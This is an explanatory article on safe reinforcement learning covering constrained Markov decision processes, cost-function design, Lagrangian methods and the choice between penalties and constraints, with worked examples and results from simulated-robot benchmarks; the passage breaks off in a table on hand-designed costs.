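# Designing safe reinforcement learning systems: how the cost, the constraint and the algorithm affect one another

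## What does a safe reinforcement learning system consist of?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Developers use it when judging behaviour is easier than specifying good behaviour in advance, as in playing Go, controlling a robot hand or refining the answers of a language model.

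A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so it will sometimes try harmful actions, and it may permanently adopt those that score well. Safe reinforcement learning addresses both problems by training the agent to do its task well while keeping some measure of harm below a limit that the designer sets. The harm might be a robot striking a person, a controller damaging a power grid or a chatbot giving toxic answers, though most of the measured evidence so far comes from simulated robots.

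### Basic vocabulary

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the current state (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action, such as driving a motor forward. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is high when the step helped with the task. The outcome may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

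The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it may be random, so that in a given state the agent might turn left with probability 0.7 and otherwise go straight. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Two episodes under the same policy can give different returns, so the goal of training is a high expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

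Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used γ = 0.99 in its experiments, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, but makes the agent somewhat short-sighted.

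Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them. Most algorithms therefore train a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a state or action. Suppose the critic predicts 8 more units of reward from some state, and the robot turns left there and then collects 11. The reward was higher than predicted, so training makes the left turn more likely in that state. If the robot had collected 5, training would have made the turn less likely.

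### The constrained Markov decision process

Safe reinforcement learning uses a cost function to give each step a number for unsafe behaviour, separate from the reward. The simplest version is an indicator cost, which is 1 when a specified unsafe event occurs and 0 otherwise. Costs add up over an episode as rewards do.

The resulting model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It was already the de facto standard when Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the whole field adopt it, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, still treat it as the prevalent approach. The problem is to maximise expected return while expected total cost stays at or below the cost limit *d*:

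$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad \text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and 𝔼 is the average over the episodes that π produces. Setting γ to 1 turns off discounting. A designer can also use several cost functions, each with its own limit, but experiments usually combine them into one.

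A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Once a policy is feasible, lowering its cost further does not make it a better solution. Under a limit of 25, a policy with an expected cost of 24 is preferred to one with an expected cost of 3 if its return is even slightly higher. The best policy in a CMDP may also have to mix actions at random to meet a limit exactly, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain from Altman's results, whereas the ordinary problem always has a best policy that makes a fixed choice in each state.

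### What the designer chooses

The formula does not specify the cost function, so the designer has to decide what counts as harm and how heavily to weigh each instance. A warehouse operator might count every contact with a shelf, or only contacts above a certain force.

The constraint formulation specifies what must stay below the limit. The formula above limits the expected total cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this formulation with six other common ones, including limits on the probability of harm and on the cost at each step. Limiting the expected total remains the most widely adopted formulation, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of simulated tasks for testing safe methods. Choosing a formulation includes choosing the value of *d*.

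The algorithm determines how training enforces the constraint, and most safe algorithms build on an ordinary one that ignores cost. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such ordinary algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between running the current policy to gather data and using those data to improve it. PPO keeps each update small by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%.

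PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from data gathered by the current policy, while off-policy algorithms also learn from older data. Safe versions of both kinds commonly train one critic for reward and another for cost, then combine them with a Lagrange multiplier, as described in *SGPC* (2026), a paper on stabilising off-policy training. The multiplier is a weight on cost that rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violations and calls the changes to PPO's code "relatively small". The resulting algorithm is called PPO-Lagrangian.

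The choices of cost, constraint and algorithm affect one another, although Wachi and colleagues describe the usual order as formulating the problem first and then finding an algorithm to suit it. Expected total cost has the same additive structure as expected return, so an algorithm can merge the two into one weighted reward and train as usual. A limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state lacks that structure, and most work on it uses approximations or extra assumptions. The cost function and the limit can also leave the algorithm with nothing to enforce. Tomilin and colleagues found that on the easiest level of two of their eight tasks, even plain PPO ended within the limit, so the safe methods could differ only in return. Training settings unrelated to safety also affect the results. On a box-pushing task, cutting PPO's clipping fraction from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward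 of three safe methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which took them past a rival method. A ranking of algorithms therefore depends on the cost function, limit and training settings used.

### A two-route example

A delivery robot must carry a parcel and can take either of two routes, with a cost limit of 1.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 |

One episode is one delivery. The robot picks its route once, at the start, and there is no discounting. A policy is therefore a single number, the probability *p* of taking route A. The robot always takes A if *p* = 1, always takes B if *p* = 0, and chooses randomly for values in between. The example is small enough to work out by hand, but it has the same central conflict as larger problems, since the route with the higher reward also exceeds the cost limit.

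### The standard simulated tasks

Much of the evidence comes from two families of task, the first of which is navigation. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, the set of environments that Ray and colleagues describe. Its simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. In the Goal task, the robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a marked circle, which then moves to a new place. Other circles are hazards. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside one incurs a cost of 1. The shortest path to the goal may cross a hazard. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

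In the second family, a simulated walking robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Ji and colleagues, whose Safety-Gymnasium extends OpenAI's suite, define the cost for a robot moving in a plane as

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}>v_{\text{limit}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *v* with the subscripts *x* and *y* is the speed in each direction. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the limit is 2.62 metres per second; Tomilin and colleagues use the same figure at their easiest level and lower it to 1.31 at their hardest. The speed limit is part of the cost function, while the cost limit restricts how much speeding the designer tolerates. Someone who wants a slower robot can tighten either, and the two changes need not produce the same behaviour.

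The task families differ in how much return an agent loses by being safe. When Ji and colleagues trained Ant with plain PPO, it reached a return of about 5,900 and a cost of 944 per episode, so it was speeding in roughly 94% of its steps. PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost to 5, but the return fell 45% to about 3,200. A large loss is unsurprising because the task rewards the speed that the cost penalizes. In navigation, avoiding hazards can reduce the return only slightly. In one Goal episode that Tomilin and colleagues plot, plain PPO cut through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a safe method went around most of them and still reached 31. But staying within the cost limit is not always easy in navigation. On the easier Goal task with hazards in Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 12.5, less than half of PPO's 26.3, and its cost was still 37.6.

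That figure counts as a failure because the usual cost limit on these tasks is 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues used this limit for every constrained algorithm they tested, and both later suites kept it as the default. With an indicator cost and an episode of 1,000 steps, it allows an average of 25 unsafe steps, or 2.5% of the episode. The limit has a different meaning under other cost functions. In the CRAX version of Goal, for example, the cost of some hazards rises as the robot goes deeper into them, so a cost of 25 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of unsafe steps.

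Discounting can also cause confusion. Researchers often write the CMDP with discounted costs but, like Tomilin and colleagues, check the undiscounted total against the limit. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to only about 2.5 after discounting, so a designer who applied the limit of 25 to the discounted sum would permit roughly ten times as much unsafe behaviour.

These tasks are abstractions. Ray and colleagues modelled theirs loosely on safety problems in robotics without trying to simulate any of them exactly, and Ji and colleagues caution that results may transfer poorly to complex real applications. But the tasks let researchers repeat experiments under controlled conditions, with a measurable conflict between reward and cost.

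### How researchers judge a method

Final return is the average return of the policy at the end of training. Final cost is that policy's average total cost per episode, which researchers compare with the limit. Both vary from one training run to the next because training involves chance. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval on a final score extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs per method, and about 22% with five. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence when a study has only two or three runs.

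Neither measure covers the harm done while the agent was still learning. For this Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training:

$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode met the limit. The simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so even a rate of 0.025 adds up to 250,000 unsafe steps, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable for most real machines.

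Ray and colleagues call their use of the cost rate "potentially controversial", but they argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. They add that the rate, unlike total cost, can be compared between runs of different lengths, and that it includes all cost rather than only the part above the limit. They concede that a bad start can have little effect on the rate of a long run, and that a run whose cost varies wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable.

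"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, ranks every agent that keeps within the cost limit above every agent that breaks it. Between two agents that keep within the limit and have trained for equally long, one is better only if it improves on return or cost rate without being worse on the other. Many pairs therefore can't be ranked. A low cost rate alone is weak evidence of a good agent, because the return may also be low. Across the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian had about a quarter of plain PPO's cost rate, but also only about a quarter of its return.

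Tomilin and colleagues instead measured only the cost above the limit during training. They tracked four safe methods on a task where a simulated humanoid must obey a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. The fourth stayed within it throughout but barely learned the task.

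## Why use a constraint instead of a penalty in the reward?

The simplest alternative to a constraint is a penalty. The designer picks a weight *w*, subtracts *w* times the cost from the reward at every step, and trains an ordinary algorithm on the result:

$$r'_t=r_t-w\,c_t$$

One of the two reasons Ray and colleagues gave in 2019 for preferring a constraint is that designers usually know what level of safety they want, but can't turn that level into a penalty weight and check it before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the task suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the most profitable policy is to drive recklessly and pay the fines. With a constraint,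 the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

The other reason is that a fixed weight does nothing to keep the agent safe while it learns, even if the final policy is safe. This is the weaker argument, because a constraint on expected cost does not guarantee safe training either. Ray and colleagues concede that the CMDP model alone does not provide a way to explore safely, and most of the safe methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded their limit during training. A constrained algorithm does at least react when the agent exceeds the limit.

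Ray and colleagues add that, past some point, lowering the cost further tends not to make the system meaningfully safer. The cost limit marks that point, and a penalty has no equivalent. Suppose the limit is 25. A cost of 20 already meets it, but a penalised agent still gains as much by cutting its cost from 20 to 10 as by cutting it from 40 to 30.

### Solving the two-route example

In the delivery example, route A earns 10 at a cost of 4, route B earns 6 at no cost, and the limit is 1. A robot that takes route A with probability *p* has an expected return of 6 + 4*p* and an expected cost of 4*p*. With a penalty, its score is

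$$(6+4p)-w(4p)=6+4p(1-w)$$

If *w* is below 1, the score rises with *p*, so the robot always takes A. If *w* is above 1, the score falls with *p*, so it always takes B. If *w* is 1, every value of *p* scores 6, so training does not favor any of them. The constraint instead requires 4*p* ≤ 1. Since the return rises with *p*, the best policy takes route A a quarter of the time.

| Objective | Probability of route A | Expected return | Expected cost |
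|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, *w* below 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Penalty, *w* above 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average cost limit of 1 | 0.25 | 7 | 1 |

No fixed weight reliably leads to the policy in the last row. Changing the limit does not help the designer find such a weight, because the two routes tie at a weight of 1 whatever the limit is. With a limit of 2, the best policy takes A half the time and earns 8, and with a limit of 3, it takes A three quarters of the time and earns 9.

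The example also shows why a CMDP can need a randomised policy. A robot that always takes the same route has a cost of either 0 or 4, and the limit lies in between. Taking the higher-scoring route every time would exceed the limit, but taking it only some of the time can keep the average cost within it. Without the constraint, randomising would never help, because the average of two scores can't exceed the higher one. Each delivery still has a cost of 0 or 4, so a randomised policy suits only a designer who cares about the average.

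### Is there always a right weight?

A defender of penalties can reply that 1 is the only weight at which the best constrained policy is among the highest-scoring policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a weight exists for any CMDP in which rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

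The proof concerns the Lagrangian, which charges the agent only for cost above the limit and credits it for cost below. In the two-route example, with weight λ, it is

$$L(p,\lambda)=(6+4p)-\lambda(4p-1)$$

For a feasible policy, the second term of *L* is never negative, so the highest value of *L* for any weight is an upper bound on the best feasible return. Here the bound is 10 − 3λ for weights up to 1 and 6 + λ for larger ones. Its lowest value is 7, at λ = 1, which equals the best feasible return. The difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return is called the duality gap, and here it is zero.

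Paternain and colleagues show that CMDPs have no duality gap, unlike many optimisation problems. They describe each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are averages too. The return-cost frontier, the curve of the best return achievable at each level of cost, therefore has no dips that maximising a weighted sum of return and cost would miss. Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, but they show that the resulting loss shrinks as the network's approximation improves.

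Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for constraints across deep learning, give an example where mixing is unavailable and the gap is positive. The task is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* below a limit. Penalty weights on sin *x* below 1 give *x* = π/2, which breaks the limit, and weights above 1 give *x* = 0, which is needlessly cautious. At a weight of 1 these two answers tie, as in the two-route example, but the correct answer here lies between them and scores worse than both. An adaptive multiplier finds it if the multiplier's updates are damped.

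For CMDPs, varying the weights gives the same frontier as varying the limits. But the theorem does not supply the weight for a given limit, and Paternain and colleagues say that stating the limit is often considerably simpler. Even the right weight does not always identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that moves between a base and two sites. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base.

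The best policy picks between the two available moves at random and spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a reward equal to the site's weight for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights are 1, every policy, including the best one, scores the same.

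An adaptive weight has a related problem. In experiments by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the weights rose and fell around 1 while the policy switched between always staying at a site and always leaving. The requirements were met on average over time, but no single policy met them, so a designer who stopped training and deployed the latest policy would have deployed one that failed the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by giving the policy the current weights as an input and continuing to adjust them during use. However, a fixed weight is enough if only one policy maximises the weighted score at the right weight, because that policy is then the solution.

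The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the designer knows only the range in which one probability lies and wants a policy that works for every value in that range. The duality gap is then positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

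### Searching for weights by trial and error

In practice, designers find weights by training repeatedly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how that search grows with the number of requirements. They were working on video game characters at Ubisoft, and their agent had to cross an arena to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time.

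Roy and colleagues gave each requirement its own penalty weight and tried every combination of seven values per weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained an agent with each combination for three million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
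| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The range of workable weights depends on how much each requirement conflicts with the task, as well as on the number of requirements. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, and all seven weights satisfied that requirement. Lava lies in the agent's way, so avoiding it conflicts with the task and leaves a much narrower range of workable weights.

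The search was coarse and trained only one agent per combination of weights, so its failure to find a good set does not prove that none exists. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search method would reduce the work. Their constrained agent needed extra design work too. When they imposed five requirements at once, it satisfied all of them but made no progress towards the goal. It succeeded only after they added a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and it did best when they also let that constraint's multiplier raise the weight on the main reward. These runs lasted ten million steps, more than three times as long as those in the penalty search.

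Ramirez and colleagues found the same pattern in a supervised learning task, where a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the closest penalised model that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a working weight between 1 and 2.15. The adaptive method made each run about 5% longer, which is little compared with the time needed to repeat the whole run.

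Work on physical robots also suggests that constraints reduce tuning. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) trained controllers for several legged robots with only one reward coefficient to tune, whereas conventional reward functions for such robots can have a dozen terms.

### When the limit is zero

A designer who wants to avoid harm altogether can sometimes calculate a large enough penalty in advance. In the two-route example, a limit of zero means always taking route B, and any penalty weight above 1 has the same result.

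*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the penalty must be when an unsafe state is permanent and the agent loses *C* at every step once it is there. Suppose that the outcome of each action is certain, that rewards lie between *r*_min and *r*_max, and that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within *H* steps. At worst, the agent collects the maximum reward for *H* steps and pays the penalty from then on, whereas a safe agent collects at least the minimum reward for ever. The safe action is the better one whenever

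$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 per step if *H* is 10, and 1.73 if *H* is 100. Harm that arrives later needs a larger penalty because the agent discounts it more. The designer must know *H*, and a safe action must always be available.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, extend the idea to environments with chance. They consider tasks where entering an unsafe state ends the episode, and seek a penalty that makes the optimal policy enter such states as rarely as possible. Any final reward below the following value is sufficient:

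$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

*R*_min and *R*_max are the lowest and highest rewards. *D* is the longest expected time to finish an episode, and *K* (*C* in the paper) measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, *D* = 50 and *K* = 0.5, the final reward must be below −110. *D* and *K* are hard to measure, so the paper's algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the lowest and highest values the critic has predicted.

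The test was a harder version of Safety Gym's Goal task, in which touching a hazard ends the episode. Over ten runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than two constrained methods with a limit of 0, but also earned a lower return. The constrained methods learned risky policies that collected reward quickly and often crashed.

This is good evidence for penalties in tasks of that kind, but the comparison favors them. When costs can't be negative, no policy can have a cost below a limit of 0, so Slater's condition fails and a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that 0 was nevertheless the best limit they found for the constrained methods. They also note that their method covers only harms that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad.

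### Ending the episode on a violation

Another way to discourage harm without a separate constraint is to terminate the episode when the agent does something unsafe, so that it loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. This works only if future rewards are positive, since an agent that expects negative rewards would gain by ending the episode early. *SoloParkour* (2024), a project on a four-legged robot, therefore adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step survived and raises any negative total reward to zero.

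*CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) made the penalty gradual. A violation removes a fraction δ of the current and future reward, as if the episode had ended with probability δ, but the simulation continues. The fraction grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum that the designer sets for each constraint. The penalty is also proportional to the reward at the time of the violation. At δ = 0.25, a robot with 100 units of expected reward remaining loses 25, and one with 10 loses 2.5.

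They trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraint terms on things such as joint torque, foot impact and posture. The table gives simulated results on flat ground, averaged over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends the episode | 0 | Not applicable |
| Gradual termination | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| Constrained version of PPO | 593.2 | 8% |

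Immediate termination probably failed because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, and so never earns a reward to learn from. Chane-Sane and colleagues kept a maximum δ of 1 for collisions and hard foot impacts. For most other constraints, they raised the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which let the robot make mistakes early. The policies also worked on the physical robot, which crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

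The comparison with constrained PPO is less conclusive, because Chane-Sane and colleagues used their own implementation of it and had to turn two of the constraints into rewards before it would learn. Their method has no cost limit. The 0.5% results from the maximum values chosen for δ, and a designer who needed 0.1% would have to adjust those values and train again, as with a penalty weight.

### The reward hypothesis

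Some researchers object to constraints on principle. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If so, a well-chosen reward should make a separate cost unnecessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite the hypothesis in support of their approach.

The two-route example seems to contradict it, since no fixed pair of rewards makes "route A a quarter of the time" the uniquely best policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) argues more generally that a reward depending only on the current state and action cannot express a class of problems that includes CMDPs. The paper instead lets the reward change during training in response to the policy, and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier has the same effect. Adding information to the state can also help. If the delivery robot counted its trips, a reward that favoured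 route A on every fourth trip would give an average cost of exactly 1.

Whether the reward hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a reward and a state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the conditions under which it holds. In practice, a designer needs to know whether a single reward or several objectives would be easier to specify. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. Roy and colleagues point out that even if a suitable single reward exists, it may be too complicated for a person to devise.

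### When a penalty is enough

A penalty is a better choice than a constraint when the designer knows how much the harm costs. If a delivery earns £5 and each scratched shelf costs £20 to repair, the penalty weight is the repair bill, and a limit on scratches could force the robot to give up profitable deliveries. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend penalties for mild preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, such as smoothness of movement.

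A penalty can also be enough when harm ends the task and the aim is to make harm as rare as possible, or when a single requirement barely conflicts with the task, as with the marker in the arena. In the second case, a few training runs will show whether a wide range of penalty weights works.

The case for a constraint is strongest when the system must meet a specified figure, especially if it must meet several. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. Lowering a penalty weight and raising a stated cost limit both relax the safety requirement, but the first can pass for routine tuning, while anyone who reads the specification can see the second.

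## What should count as a cost, and who writes the cost function?

A cost function turns a judgement about harm into a number for each step, and two functions that describe the same hazard can lead to very different behaviour. Most take one of three forms. The indicator cost described earlier records only whether the unsafe event occurred. A graded cost grows with the event's severity, measured for example by how deep a robot has driven into a hazard or how far it has exceeded a speed limit. A terminal cost is applied once, when a failure such as a crash ends the episode.

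Ray and colleagues made indicator costs the default in Safety Gym. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, a study of how to design costs automatically, give a graded cost for the same kind of hazard:

$$c_t=\max(0,\;R-d_t)$$

Here *R* is the radius of the hazard and *d*ₜ is the robot's distance from its centre. The cost is zero outside the hazard and equals the robot's depth inside it.

### What each form encourages

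Suppose a robot has to get past a circular hazard with a radius of 1 metre and a post at its centre. It can skirt the edge, cut across quickly, or crash into the post, which ends the episode.

| Behaviour | Steps in hazard | Average depth | Indicator cost | Graded cost | Terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skirts the edge | 10 | 0.1 m | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cuts across | 4 | 0.5 m | 4 | 2.0 | 0 |
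| Hits the post | 3 | 0.6 m | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |

The indicator cost depends only on time spent in the hazard, so it is lowest for the crash, which ends the episode after three steps inside. The graded cost is lowest for skirting, but the robot can still linger near the edge, since 20 steps at a depth of 0.1 metres add no more cost than four at 0.5. Under the terminal cost, skirting and cutting across both have zero cost, so the agent has no reason to keep a safe distance from the post as long as it doesn't hit it.

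An indicator suits a line that the robot must not cross, and a graded cost suits harm that varies in degree, such as the force of a contact. A designer can also combine them. Adding 10 to the graded cost when the robot crashes gives totals of 1, 2 and 11.8, which is probably the order most people would want. But the designer then has to decide how many shallow incursions are as bad as one crash, and the same kind of weighting problem makes penalties hard to set.

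### From a cost limit to a rate of occurrence

The main advantage of an indicator cost is that its limit has a plain meaning. The expected value of an indicator is the probability of the event, so Roy and colleagues can rewrite the expected total cost as

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{event at }t]\right]=Z\cdot\Pr(\text{event}),\qquad Z=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t$$

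where Pr(event) is the probability of the event at a randomly chosen step, with later steps less likely to be chosen if there is discounting. Dividing the cost limit by *Z* gives the highest rate at which the event may occur. Without discounting, *Z* is simply the number of steps, which is how the usual limit of 25 becomes a rate of 2.5%.

In practice, Roy and colleagues average the indicator over all the steps in a batch of data, weighting each step equally, and compare the result with the desired rate. A game designer can then ask for a character to be in lava at most 1% of the time without first finding out what costs are typical. Other cost functions can require a separate experiment to find that out. Roy and colleagues mention one earlier study of walking robots in which the researchers had to train plain PPO and measure the cost it incurred before they could choose sensible limits.

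The same rate can result from different distributions of events. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a character in lava 1% of the time might spend ten steps there in every episode, or spend one whole episode in a hundred there. A toe in the lava and complete immersion also count as the same event unless the designer gives each its own indicator and limit.

### Bonuses, penalties and the end of an episode

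The crash in the example incurred little cost because costs stop accumulating when the episode ends. Any score that adds up step by step similarly creates an incentive to lengthen or shorten the episode, depending on the score's sign. Suppose a designer wants a character to look at a marker on its way to a goal, and the episode ends at the goal. If the character gets a bonus of 1 for each step spent looking, it can earn ten times as much by taking 100 steps as by taking ten, so it has a reason to take longer. If it instead gets a penalty for each step spent looking elsewhere, it has a reason to end the episode early, even by dying.

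Turning a bonus into a penalty therefore does more than reverse the preference. Roy and colleagues recommend replacing the indicator *I* with 1 − *I* instead. "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" then becomes "look elsewhere at most 10% of the time", and the requirement is still an upper limit on a cost that is never negative.

The claim that this leaves the agent's tendency to end episodes unaffected seems too strong. While the agent exceeds the limit, the Lagrange multiplier penalizes every step that incurs a cost, so the agent can still avoid some of the penalty by ending the episode early. This incentive is weaker than under a fixed penalty because the multiplier falls once the agent is within the limit. Measuring cost per step instead of total cost also helps, since a short episode contributes fewer steps as well as less cost.

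### Why equivalent costs can train differently

Sometimes the designer has only a terminal cost. A human supervisor or an automatic monitor often just stops the robot when something goes wrong, without identifying which earlier actions caused the problem. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) turns these stop signals into a cost for every step. Its agents learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes with no new trials.

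The method first trains a neural network to predict, from the episode so far, whether it will end in a violation. The cost of each step is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predictions over a four-step episode are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the episode does end in a violation. The four steps have costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the method adds the missing 0.1 to the last step so that the total is 1. In a safe episode, the same correction brings the total to 0.

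Each episode's total cost is unchanged, so each policy's expected cost is too. The same policies are therefore feasible, the best of them is the same, and the Lagrangian is unchanged for any policy and multiplier. A network that predicts badly puts cost on the wrong steps, but the correction on the last step still restores the episode's total.

However, the proof adds up costs without discounting, while the algorithm that Gelo and colleagues trained discounts future costs. Discounting makes a cost count for more when it is moved to an earlier step, so the two costs are only approximately equivalent for that algorithm.

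If the best policy is the same, the benefit has to come from training. Practical algorithms use a critic to estimate a policy's expected cost because the true value is unknown. A terminal cost is nonzero only on the last step of a failed episode. If one episode in ten fails and each lasts 100 steps, that is one step in 1,000, and the critic must learn from those few examples how dangerous all the earlier states were. The redistributed cost gives the critic useful numbers throughout the episode.

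Gelo and colleagues tested this on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each task they recorded 5,000 episodes, mostly from policies that ignored safety, and cut each one off at the first violation. They then trained the same constrained algorithm on the terminal cost, on the redistributed cost, and on a cost from a classifier meant to recognise dangerous steps. Redistribution reduced violations roughly fivefold. On the highway, the critic trained on terminal costs gave values near zero even to states with the car already dangerously close to another vehicle, whereas with the redistributed cost the critic's values rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

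There was no statistically significant loss of return (*p* = 0.35), but with about five training runs per method, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. The method also performed better than the alternatives when labels were bad, both when stop signals came up to 15 steps early or late and when 20% of episodes had the wrong label. Its main weakness is that the network learns which situations come before violations, and these may not be the causes. If drivers in the data brake hard just before they crash, the network will learn to assign a high cost to braking.

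### Searching for a better cost

Redistribution keeps the total cost of each episode, but a designer can also add new costs that make the agent more cautious. AutoCost was an early attempt to find such costs automatically, with the aim of training agents that never entered a hazard. It tested PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an on-policy algorithm that chooses each small update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. Both reached an average cost of about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but neither reached 0 when the limit was 0.

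When the limit was lowered further, to −1, CPO reached zero violations but with a much lower return, because an impossible limit makes it work only to reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of 0.

He and colleagues then tried changing the cost by hand. In the formulas below, *d* is the distance to the nearest hazard.

| Cost at each step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
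| Distance lost since the last step, or 0 if the robot moved away | No violations, poor return | Almost no violations, satisfactory return |
| *d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ, which is negative if the robot moved away | Violations continue | Violations continue |
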